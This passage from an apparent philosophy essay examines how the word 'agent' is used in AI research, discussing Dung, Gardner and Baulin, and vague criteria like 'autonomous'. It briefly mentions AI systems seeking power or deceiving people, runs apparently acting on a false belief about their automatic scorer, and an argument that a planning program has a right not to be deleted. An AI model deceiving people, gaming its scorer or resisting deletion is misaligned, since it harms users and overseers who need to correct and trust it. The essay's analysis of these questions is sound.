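The meaning of "agent" therefore does not support the further claim that an agent is a maximiser, though there may be other evidence for it in particular cases. Companies have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals such as profit very effectively, so engineers might build something close to a maximiser even if agency doesn't require it.

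The worry about dangerous AI also doesn't depend on the claim. Dung restates the worry in terms of particular abilities. A system without goals would not systematically seek power, and one that could not make long-term plans would probably not gain much. A system that starts its own activities and carries them out without help is harder for people to stop. A system without either ability could still do great harm by deceiving people, or if someone used it as a weapon. We can assess each of these claims without first deciding what an agent is.

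### Whether AI researchers should drop the concept

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think the concept of an agent may be holding AI research back. They argue that it encourages engineers to imitate humans and to look for a single thing that has beliefs and goals. A language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and they think talk of its "beliefs" adds nothing precise to a description of these calculations and can hide how the system works. They want researchers to pay more attention to intelligence that is spread across a system, as in ant colonies, schools of fish, or materials that sense and respond without a central controller.

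These alternatives are worth investigating, but the case against the concept of an agent is weaker. Wooldridge and Jennings pointed out that a complete technical description of a computer is a hopeless way to explain why a menu appears when someone clicks on an icon. Likewise, the OpenAI runs of July 2026 seem to have had a false belief about their automatic scorer, which explains their behaviour far better than arrays of numbers would. This explanation may be incomplete, but people would understand less without it.

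Gardner and Baulin also cite as evidence a persistent gap between theoretical criticism and practical work, which they found in a map of the research literature. This gap may show that engineers ignore philosophers, but not that engineers would have made faster progress with another concept. Gardner and Baulin themselves warn against abandoning established designs before anyone has thoroughly tested the alternatives.

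Their replacement vocabulary has the same problem as the word it is meant to replace, because whether some of its terms apply depends on the context. They call systems "agential" if they produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably includes only living things. "Agentic" systems merely give the impression of pursuing goals by themselves, and "non-agentic" systems are tools that do not give this impression. But a chess program may give this impression to a beginner and not to the person who wrote it, so whether it counts as agentic depends on who is looking.

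Gardner and Baulin are more persuasive about responsibility. They warn that calling a machine an agent may lead people to trust it too much and may make it unclear who is accountable for what it does. The travel company's excuse is a simple example. But the customer can respond by asking who chose the program and who profits from it, and would need to ask the same questions if everyone called the program a tool.

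### What stating the criterion can fix

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. It then explicitly adopts Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, so a reader can check whether a system it calls an agent would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Nothing in the definition is about blame or suffering.

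Stating a criterion is less useful if its terms are as unsettled as "agent". "Autonomous" is the clearest example. For Wooldridge and Jennings, an autonomous system works without direct human intervention and has some control over what it does. For Dung, it has to start acting by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the self-driving car 4 out of 5 for autonomy because it needs so little supervision. Formosa and colleagues use such a car to illustrate the most basic level of autonomy, since it does not examine and endorse its own values. A researcher who says only that agents must be autonomous has therefore hardly stated a criterion. It would help to say how the criterion applies to a few awkward cases, as Franklin and Graesser did with the payroll program.

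Replacing "agent" with a new word does not help much either. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* reports that researchers increasingly prefer "agentic" because "agent" is ambiguous. But Bent finds that people now use the two words interchangeably, so "agentic" has become ambiguous in the same way.

People also repeat verdicts about agency without the definitions behind them. Bent gives the example of a non-profit group that distinguished "agenticity", roughly a system's ability to achieve complex goals with little supervision, from "agentiality", the degree to which it is actually authorised to represent its user. People working on public policy have already cited this distinction, which is useful because a program can be very capable without being authorised to act for anyone. But a journalist or politician who reads that a system is "highly agentic" may not know which was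 meant, however carefully the original paper defined its terms.

A general theory of agency would not prevent it either. With such a theory, people would know which machines are agents, and ideally why. But the hospital's lawyer would still have to ask who had authority to accept the delivery, and a regulator would still have to ask how much damage the robot could do. People could still misuse the classification, as they could with the bear.

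Carrying conclusions from one meaning to another is therefore the most serious of the three harms, and it depends least on whether a general theory exists. To avoid it, people must state both their criterion and the premise that connects it to their conclusion. For example, someone who argues that a program's long-term planning gives it a right not to be deleted must add that frustrating those plans would wrong the program. That ethical claim needs its own defence, even if the program clearly meets the definition of an agent.
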